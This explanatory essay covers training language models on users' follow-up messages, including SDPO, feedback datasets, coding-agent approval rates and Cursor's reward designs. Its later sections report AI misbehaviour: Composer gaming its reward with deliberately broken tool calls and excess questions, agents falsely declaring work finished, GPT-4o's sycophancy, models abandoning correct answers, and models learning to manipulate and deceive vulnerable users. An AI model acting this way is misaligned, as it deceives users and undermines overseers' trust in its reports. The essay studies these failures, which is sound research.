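Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍₌₁…ᵢ₋₁₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍₌₁…ᵢ₋₁₎)

Both terms take the earlier tokens of the answer as given. With invented probabilities, the water example might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the objection | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
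| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Most of the blame falls on the comma, where the model could have stopped. The word "is" gets none, because once the model has written "YES, water", the next word is predictable with or without the objection. The model therefore uses its own understanding of the message to locate the mistake, which required special methods in robots.

The update is nearly the same as in COACH, the method that treats a trainer's mark as a judgement relative to the learner's usual behaviour:

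θ ← θ + α Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ)

The advantage takes the place of the trainer's +1 or −1, and each token gets its own.

The same update can be described as distillation, which normally means training one model to match the output probabilities of another. Here, the model that has seen the objection is the teacher and the model that hasn't is the student. The method's name is therefore Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. The student minimises

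Σ KL(π(· | x, y₍₌₁…ᵢ₋₁₎) ‖ π(· | x, o, y₍₌₁…ᵢ₋₁₎))

where KL is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and the teacher stays fixed during each update. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the token-by-token update matches this one on average, and they use it in their experiments because it is simpler.

However, the two updates differ in a single step. Suppose the model would have stopped after "YES" with probability 0.55, and the objection raises this to 0.97. Full distillation directly makes stopping more likely. The token-by-token update uses only the comma the model wrote, so it makes the comma less likely and spreads the freed probability among the other tokens.

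### Does this maximise what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also connect the advantage to a reward r(x, y) that the user has in mind but never states. Averaged over the messages she might send, they find that

E[log π(y | x, o) − log π(y | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where Z is a normalising term. The result needs two assumptions, which they describe as clearly idealised. The first is that the user chooses her message in proportion to p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)), so that messages with a better expected outcome are more likely. This is close to reward-rational choice. The second is that the model reacts to the message like a Bayesian reasoner, with π(y | x, o) proportional to π(y | x) × p(o | x, y).

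Taken literally, the second assumption would make training reinforce the answer the user complained about. Suppose "YES" and "YES, water is wet." are equally likely answers, and the complaint follows the long answer half of the time and the short one 1% of the time. A Bayesian who hears the complaint will be 98% sure that it followed the long answer. The long answer's advantage is log(0.98 / 0.5), or about +0.67, so training would make that answer more likely. Real models usually make it less likely, because they are prompted to use the message as guidance, not to guess what provoked it.

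Another gap in the argument is that Z depends on the answer, so the answer with the highest r − log Z may not have the highest r. The proposition is best read as an analogy, and the case for the method rests on its experiments.

*UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses follow-up messages to steer a model without changing its weights, makes a weaker assumption. It assumes that when a message contains feedback, the answer after it will satisfy the user more, on average, than the answer before it. This can fail for an individual message if the model misunderstands the feedback, the user is moving on to the next part of her task, or her goals have changed.

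### What 14,000 conversations taught four models

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat, which is a large collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. WildFeedback contains about 3% of those conversations, chosen for signs of dissatisfaction, correction or requests for revision. About 6,000 of its 20,000 conversations ended after one answer, so they had no follow-up to learn from. The other 14,000 supplied about 50,000 interactions, each with a prompt, an answer and the next message.

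Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models with these interactions. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a language model as the judge of answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. Higher is better throughout:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, maths and coding | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
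| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Nearly all of the changes are improvements, though most are small. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain on AlpacaEval but also the only clear loss, on hard maths and coding prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can interpret follow-ups reliably, which smaller models do less well. That would explain the loss but not the large gain. Qwen3-4B may have learned more about what makes an answer appealing than what makes it correct.

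The experiment had to train Qwen and Olmo on WildChat users' objections to answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which biases the update. A model that would never have added "water is wet" gains little from learning not to, while the mistakes it does tend to make may never appear in the data. The standard correction requires the probabilities that the GPT models gave to their own tokens, which are not available for these conversations. Using approximate probabilities hardly changed the results.

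Training directly on the logged answers was much worse, cutting Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2. This is unsurprising, since some of the answers came from weaker models and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. But it shows that the gains didn't come from simply imitating GPT-4.

Choosing the right conversations also helped. Trained on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 on AlpacaEval and 84.5 on IFEval, compared with 51.9 and 85.0 when trained on selected conversations. With the random conversations, its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4, and its creative writing score rose from 13.7 to only 14.0, compared with 16.2 with the selected ones. The random conversations therefore produced only about half as much improvement on AlpacaEval and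 IFEval, and much less in creative writing.

### Adapting to one user

In a second set of experiments, the models learned from their own answers, one conversation after another. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who liked short, casual text for beginners. A judge preferred its summaries to the untrained model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. The model updated its weights after every 16 interactions, so it had updated them only about three times in the first 50.

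The trained model did as well as the original model with the user's whole profile in its prompt, and sometimes better. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style. In a longer run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. These included a dislike of emojis and of opening praise such as "Good question".

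In the summary task, Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the results, working from the same written profile. The win rates therefore measure how closely the trained model matched Qwen3-8B's reading of that profile. A real user would be less consistent and often wouldn't bother to complain. Smaller models became too unreliable to play the users during the longer run, so the researchers had to switch to Claude Haiku 4.5.

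Many follow-up messages aren't feedback. In one test, the model wrote a work email and the user then asked "What is 27*4?" The advantages were close to zero throughout the email, because knowing the next question hardly changes how one would write the email. Sometimes they were slightly positive, so a change of subject can count as weak approval. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" received large negative advantages.

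A user may ask for a formal version to compare it with the first, not because the first was a mistake. SDPO treats any message that would have changed the answer as a reason to change it next time, so it can teach the model to apply one user's preference to people who don't share it.

### Evidence that follow-ups are noisy

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had objected to, either with the objection in view or from the original request alone. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the rewrites. The comparison also included rewritten answers to randomly chosen prompts and the KTO method, which uses only good and bad labels. These are the results with conversations from WildChat:

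| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Good and bad labels | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random prompts, answered afresh | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Prompts that drew objections, answered afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same prompts, rewritten using the objection | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

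On MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, using the objection gave the best result for both models. On WildBench, where the requests are longer and harder, it gave the worst result of the three kinds of rewriting, and Vicuna ended up below its starting point. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already say clearly what they want in WildBench requests. A model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may follow their explicit instructions less closely.

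Some of the noise comes from errors in detecting feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. On the task of detecting any kind of feedback in whole conversations, only 61% of the messages the model flagged contained feedback, and it flagged only 36% of the messages that did. Many "objections" in the training data were therefore probably ordinary requests.

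Users' approval can also be a misleading training signal. In the conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, users often praised a model for complying with a harmful request. Training on praised answers would teach the model to comply with such requests more often.

### Help that the judges miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies mainly in how researchers measure improvement. They took good answers to 500 hard prompts and had a model insert an error, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety detail in a piece of code. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with different amounts of simulated feedback. The table gives the share of errors they fixed:

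| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, a bare objection produced about a third of the improvement that a full correction did. This is a rare direct measurement of how much a reply's content adds to its disapproval. It also shows that a stronger model depends less on the content, because it can often find the mistake when told there is one, and usually even when not told.

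When a stronger Gemini model compared Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions, it preferred the one made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time. Even when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the stronger model sometimes preferred the other one. It chose the corrected answer 55% of the time, and 34% of the time when the feedback came from real users.

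Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback more often changed the style of an answer, which appealed to the judge. They also found that models are worse at judging problems they can't solve. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right revision 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. An automatic judge may therefore be least reliable when users know something the model doesn't.

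The evidence from real conversations is weaker than that from inserted errors. Feedback raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. But a model classified a problem as solved if the new answer addressed the feedback, which favours answers written with access to that feedback. The model's labels also agreed only weakly with human labels, with a kappa of 0.24 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for inserted errors.

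None of this involved training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the same pattern there but didn't test it.

### Why the results differ

Biased judges can explain only part of the disagreement between Kleine Buening and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. On LMSYS conversations, a reward model preferred Liu's rewrites, which were based on the user's objection, over fresh answers only 19% of the time, and this figure may well be too low. But automatic judges also scored AlpacaEval, where SDPO did well.

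The models probably matter more. Vicuna and Mistral date from 2023, while Qwen3 and Olmo3 had much better instruction training to begin with. SDPO relies on the model to interpret the objection, so a weak model would be a poor teacher.

The two studies also trained on different things. Liu and colleagues' models copied entire rewrites, and most of their improvement came from imitating a stronger model. An objection helps in that setting if it improves GPT-4o-mini's answer, which it often didn't. SDPO uses no stronger model, and if an objection doesn't change the model's probabilities, the weights don't change either. A false alarm from the feedback detector therefore does much less harm.

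Finally, WildFeedback's conversations were selected for useful feedback, and the gains shrank without that selection. Learning from follow-ups therefore works best with a capable model, an update limited to what the objection affects, and conversations in which users are actually objecting. None of these studies tested both methods on the same models and conversations, so each condition's contribution is unknown.

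### Combining the score with a hint

OpenClaw-RL, the training method for agents like Summer Yue's, takes a score from each reply and, where possible, a short hint. Wang and colleagues use the score in an ordinary reinforcement-learning update and put the hint into the model's prompt. The model then teaches itself as in SDPO, but from the hint instead of the raw message. The training loss is the sum of the two parts.

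Removing one part at a time shows what each contributes. The table gives the average number of sessions that the agent needed to adapt to its simulated users:

| Signal | Three users sharing one model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Both | 10.3 | 15.0 |

Hints alone were probably so slow because many replies don't contain one, and the scores fill those gaps.

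Hints can also make training unstable, because a hint that pushes the teacher's probabilities too far from the student's makes the update very large. Wang and colleagues therefore generate several hints and choose the one that gives the most overlap between the student's most likely tokens and the teacher's. With a larger model, choosing hints by overlap took about 12.5 sessions, while choosing them at random took 16.1, no better than using the score alone (15.8).

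They also limit how much a single token can count. In the personal-agent experiments, the difference in log-probability was limited to 1, so the comma in the water example would count as −1 instead of −3. In a separate tool-use experiment, answers trained without a limit kept growing until half of them ran out of space, compared with a fifth with the limit.

In their experiments, adaptation took 31.0 sessions instead of 10.3 when the distillation update used only the token the model had written and left out the four most likely alternatives. Kleine Buening and colleagues used this one-token form in SDPO. Its estimate is correct on average, but probably noisy when a model updates after only 16 examples. The two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure that SDPO would gain as much from including the alternatives.

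### Choosing what the teacher sees

Condensing the message also seems useful outside conversation. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) compares the effects of showing an agent's teacher different information about a completed task. When the teacher saw a demonstration, the trained agent did worse than the untrained one on every benchmark, because the teacher could copy later actions that the student could not know. Feedback from the environment helped, and a compressed account of what had happened helped most.

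The compressed version solved 34.9% of simulated customer-service tasks in about half the computing time of a standard reinforcement-learning method, which solved 33.2%. The hindsight in that test didn't come from users' objections. But a user who pastes in the full solution may cause the same problem as a demonstration, because the teacher can copy the solution without the student learning how to find it.

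Li and colleagues adapt SDPO to separate the parts of a message that should change the model's general behaviour from those that shouldn't. Their system, SLIFT, splits each message into single points and compares each with the original request:

- A point is a "Fix" if every valid answer to the request must satisfy it. "I said YES or NO only" is a Fix, since the request already demanded it.
- A point is a "Spec" if it selects among answers that were already valid, such as a request to explain something with a kitchen analogy.
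- A point is "Null" if it gives no reliable direction for the original task, such as a request for an unrelated poem.

SLIFT trains the model's default behaviour only on Fixes, and trains a second, small set of weights on Specs. Null points don't change either one. For each new request, the second set of weights uses the request and the default answer to determine whether a refinement is needed.

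The update for Fixes also includes a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour:

KL(student ‖ teacher with the Fix) + λ KL(student ‖ original model)

For a single choice of token, the best compromise is a weighted geometric average of the two sets of probabilities. In the water example, the original model writes the comma with probability 0.40 and the teacher with 0.02. If λ is 1, the student's target is about 0.11 instead of 0.02. A larger λ would preserve more of the model's other behaviour but leave more of the fault in place.

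Li and colleagues report strong results on two collections of user feedback, MemoryBench and WildFB. But the sorting depends on the model's interpretation of what the request required, so if that interpretation is wrong, the model may also misclassify the user's objection.

SLIFT and OpenClaw-RL give some independent support for learning from a model's own reaction to feedback. But both change the method, and neither repeats the WildFeedback experiment with the same models, so the gains in Kleine Buening and colleagues' table still lack a direct replication.

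### Months of learning from polite users

Most of these experiments train a model once or follow it for a few hundred interactions. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small models through up to a year of simulated daily work. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study covered 127 such runs, most in a simulated online shop.

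In some runs, the judge was a separate small model that read only the user's request and reaction. Its main weakness was mistaking politeness for approval. The first version classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with more than 90% confidence. The second version learned from a larger and more varied set of reactions, but it still counted some polite messages as approval when the user had given up. Three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the language model trained on these errors on the first night.

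Even a judge that makes few mistakes can do this much damage if the model usually fails. When Kongsilp tested the second version on a kind of task it hadn't been trained on, it misread up to 8% of negative reactions as positive. If a model fails 27 of its 30 tasks, an 8% error rate lets through about two failures, alongside at most three real successes. In the 14-day shop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower results (rank correlation −0.81 across 97 runs).

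The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes. They then slowly declined, although the lessons were still mostly correct. By day 60 these runs were no better than those in which the model judged itself. Clear verdicts were rare, so there may have been too few correct lessons to maintain what the model had learned.

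A judge that interprets users' reactions accurately can still accept failed attempts if the users wrongly believe the agent succeeded. In a set of customer-service tasks, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database, so they didn't know whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge interpreted their reactions accurately, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

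SDPO might not fail in the same way, because a user's thanks may barely change the probabilities of an answer. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe answers, since the method can't distinguish a well-meant correction from a manipulative one. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the follow-up, so that the teacher considers them before it reacts to the user. They have not tested this, and it would depend on the model recognising the manipulation.

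## The replies people really give and what systems learn from them

Researchers can make simulated users react to every attempt, but people who use an agent at work reply when the program requires it, when something annoys them, or not at all. The best figures on how often each happens are for coding agents, which write and run code in a developer's own project. Many of these figures come from the companies that sell the agents.

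### Approving almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running most commands. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. When the agent presented whole plans, users rejected 39% of them.

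Two other sources cover what people do once the agent is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts how often users interrupt Claude Code in the middle of a turn. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had chosen to share, and counted how often they objected after the agent had finished. The last column of this table is calculated from the shares, and gives the most information that one such reply could carry:

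| What the person responds to | Refusals or objections | Upper limit per reply |
|---|---|---|
| One command, in a permission prompt | 3% | 0.19 bits |
| A turn in progress | 5–9% | 0.29–0.44 bits |
| A plan | 39% | 0.96 bits |
| A finished turn | about 46% | 1.00 bits |

The rows cover different people and months, and language models decided which of the developers' messages were objections. The gap between 3% and 46% is still too large for these factors to explain. A yes to a single command is so predictable that a system could learn very little from it, even if the person had read the command carefully.

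Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. But the decline within a session is what we would expect if approval had become a habit.

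Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous, and that people approve 98% of the safe commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. A yes then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.88%. A yes given after 50 prompts lowers it only to 0.97%. A refusal is more informative and raises the chance to 6.4%, but refusals are rare.

Habitual approval also weakens the case for asking. The inbox agent in the off-switch game had a plan worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and waiting for a rational person to decide was worth 6. If the person approves good and bad plans at the rates just given, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.98 − 0.4 × 20 × 0.864, or about −1, so the agent would serve her better by dropping the plan without asking.

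Many users had already stopped answering prompts case by case. By June 2026, 62% had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default on most individual and team plans. It works much like the Blocker that learned to veto an Atari agent's moves. The person sees a prompt again only if the agent can't make progress, for example after three blocked actions in a row. The classifier may well be safer than a tired reviewer, but with it the product collects fewer human verdicts on single actions.

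It seems better to ask people about plans than about commands. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and a person can reject it in a sentence. People reject plans more often than commands, but this doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because plans may also be wrong more often.

### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People who have used it for 750 sessions do so in over 40%. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

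Anthropic explains this as a change in how users supervise the agent. A new user checks each action before it happens, so she rarely needs to stop one halfway. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when it goes wrong. Suppose the agent starts something unwanted in 10% of turns. If a new user refuses half of these actions at the prompt and interrupts the other half, she interrupts 5% of turns. An experienced user who has switched the prompts off and catches nine in ten of the unwanted actions interrupts 9% of turns. If a system learned only from interruptions, its behavior with the experienced user would be scored as worse, even though it behaved the same with both.

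Experienced users may also be better at noticing trouble, as Anthropic suggests, or they may have been different from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from their first week. Following the same people over time would separate the two explanations better than comparing groups.

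Nor does every interruption mean that the agent made a mistake. Claude sorted 500,000 of them by their apparent reason:

| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| They had changed their requirements | 5% |

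The last three rows add up to 19% and are little evidence that the agent had done anything wrong. A method like RLIF, which gives −1 to the step before every takeover, would penalise the agent in all of these cases. The warehouse robot that people carried indoors when it rained had the same problem, but here the person usually types something after interrupting, so the system can often find out why.

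People also correct better agents less often. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is good for users, but it gives systems less to learn from, as Saunders and colleagues found when their Pong agent stopped misbehaving.

### What silence means in a coding session

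A developer who dislikes a piece of code can delete it without saying so in the chat. In SWE-chat, only 59.4% of the code that agents produced made it into the developers' commits, the versions they saved to the project. The largest share of the lost code was code that developers chose not to commit, and a system that reads only the chat has no record of these refusals.

Code survival is also hard to interpret. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's code may have matched what users wanted more closely in these sessions, or that users may have checked it less carefully. The second explanation is plausible because this code introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code written entirely by people.

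Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 90.67% of these, the log didn't show whether the agent had fixed the problem. The developer may have been satisfied, fixed it themselves or given up. Of the problems that visibly ended, 91.49% ended after the developer pushed back, and only 2.99% because the agent noticed its own mistake.

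The missing cases also skew the data that remain. People tend to complain in writing when an agent ignores an instruction, but they may fix a small coding error themselves in the editor. This probably explains part of why the most common complaint in the logs was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint (38% of episodes). When the agent had done more than they asked, developers were unusually likely to take over, perhaps because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to reverse. Even a written complaint may not contain enough to learn from. In 27% of the episodes, the log showed a failure but not its cause.

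Researchers and engineers therefore have to decide what silence means, and their answers differ. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a message pushes back on a coding agent. Questioning the agent's choice counts as pushback, but accepting the work and moving on doesn't. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion plug-in with the opposite default, which reports a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or edits something else.

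Both rules make sense for their product. Someone who ignores a grey line of suggested code usually doesn't want it, whereas someone who gives a coding agent its next task has usually accepted the last one. But under the ten-second rule, a person who spends twelve seconds reading a long suggestion counts as refusing it. Training on that rule would probably favour suggestions that people can judge at a glance. Studies of people teaching robots found that silence was ambiguous too, though the robot could at least learn one trainer's habits.

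### Training on the Tab key

Cursor, a code editor, has trained a product on such signals at very large scale. Its Tab model predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example:

- An accepted suggestion earns 0.75.
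- A rejected suggestion earns −0.25.
- Showing nothing earns 0.

If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, showing it is worth

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average. This is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only if it has at least a one-in-four chance. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t and −t. The designers never have to build a separate model of what people accept. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model could jump to another place in the code.

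The update multiplies the reward by ∇log π(a), as COACH does with a trainer's mark. The result is correct on average only if the suggestions came from the model now in training. Each update therefore makes the existing data out of date, and Cursor has to give the new version to users and collect their reactions. At the time, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor reports that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and usage stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Suppose, for illustration, that users accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 75. The new model would make 79 suggestions instead, of which users would accept about 25 and reject about 54. On this reading, the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.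 That is a real improvement for a tool that interrupts people as they type, but it doesn't show that the suggestions themselves got better.

### An agent that asked so that it wouldn't be blamed

Cursor then applied the method to Composer, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. In a comparison on live users, again by the company's own figures, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and the share of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, and the post gives no margins of error.

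The more useful part of the post describes two things Composer learned by mistake. At first, Cursor threw away examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Failures in those examples never counted against Composer, so it learned to make a broken call on tasks where it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good is then worth −0.2 on average, so asking is better. With these rewards, the agent will ask whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of being good. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

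With a penalty of 0.3 for each question, the agent would ask only when the chance that the developer accepts its edit is below 35%. The penalty represents the burden of a question in the off-switch game. Cursor doesn't say how it actually corrected the reward. Cursor intentionally gave its Tab model the same reward of 0 for doing nothing, because a missed suggestion does little harm. A developer who has asked for an edit loses more if she gets a question instead.

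Agents could still improve by asking more questions, up to a point. In the SWE-chat sessions with Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted or objected in half of them. Anthropic had found that Claude Code asked more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues note the disagreement but don't resolve it.

### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

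Composer's users could at least see whether the code worked. When someone talks to a model about their plans or worries, the only feedback available may be whether they liked the answer. A model that learns from this feedback can learn to please people, which researchers call sycophancy. It includes flattery and agreeing with people when they are wrong.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

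OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of an update that made its model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

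A small calculation shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose that an honest answer scores 1 on the main reward and 0.6 on thumbs, and a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the main reward has weight w and thumbs have weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when

0.3(1 − w) > 0.6w

which means when w is below 1/3. Starting from a weight of 0.5, one change that takes off 0.1 leaves honesty ahead. Two such changes bring the weight to 0.3, and training now favours flattery. The numbers are invented, but any mixture of rewards that disagree has a tipping point of this kind.

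The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI measures such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the trial shared the new reward's bias toward models that had learned to collect thumbs-ups. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' feedback was positive. None of the tests required before release checked for sycophancy.

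OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release even when the numbers look good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is sensible if people later regret advice that pleased them at the time, but some may stay satisfied with flattery for years.

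There is little evidence for these remedies. The testers' doubts were right, which supports holding back an update when experienced people object to it. But this is a single case, and in its later account OpenAI lists its remedies as plans and reports no results. Such review also conflicts with rapid training. Cursor can release a new Composer every five hours, which leaves time for automatic tests but hardly for people to spend days talking to each version.

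Approval can also reward an agent for claiming success. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, an agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes, usually by declaring it finished too early. Objections became rarer overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving false reports grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour answers that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. They didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with Kongsilp's simulation, in which customers thanked the agent for jobs it hadn't done.

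### Giving up a correct answer

People who object to an answer are often right, but a model that learns to treat every objection as a correction will also abandon correct answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked models factual questions, then told them the answer didn't seem right and asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Newer models may do better, but the incentive to give in remains wherever training rewards the user's satisfaction.

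How much an objection should change a model's mind depends on when people object. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and users object to 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer was right is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.05) ≈ 64%

The objection is strong evidence, but the model should still check the answer before giving it up. If every user who objects is sure of herself, thanks the model when it concedes and complains again when it doesn't, conceding earns +1 every time, even though it is wrong in 64% of cases. The UPSHIFT method assumes that the answer after feedback satisfies the user more than the one before. That assumption always holds here, yet it still leads to false answers.

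Training on follow-up messages can let one user's mistake affect later conversations. If a mistaken objection leads SDPO to lower the probability of a correct answer, the model becomes less likely to give that answer to anyone.

The obvious remedy is to check the objection against something other than the user. A coding agent can run the test that she says is failing, and a chatbot can look up a date. When no outside check exists, the way the objection is presented seems to matter. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to side with a user's counterargument when it came as a follow-up than when they had to judge between both positions presented together. A training system could therefore show the model the original answer and the objection side by side, without indicating which came from the user, and update only if the model judges the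 objection to be better.

This would not help much when the user knows something the model can't work out, because models are worse at judging such errors, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found. A strict check would therefore discard some of the most valuable objections along with the mistaken ones. If the check is uncertain, leaving the weights unchanged is probably better than trusting either the user or the model.

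### Learning who is easily pleased

A model that flatters everyone is easy to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model would instead learn to treat people differently according to how easily they were pleased. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. Only some of the simulated users rewarded manipulative or deceptive answers.

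The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

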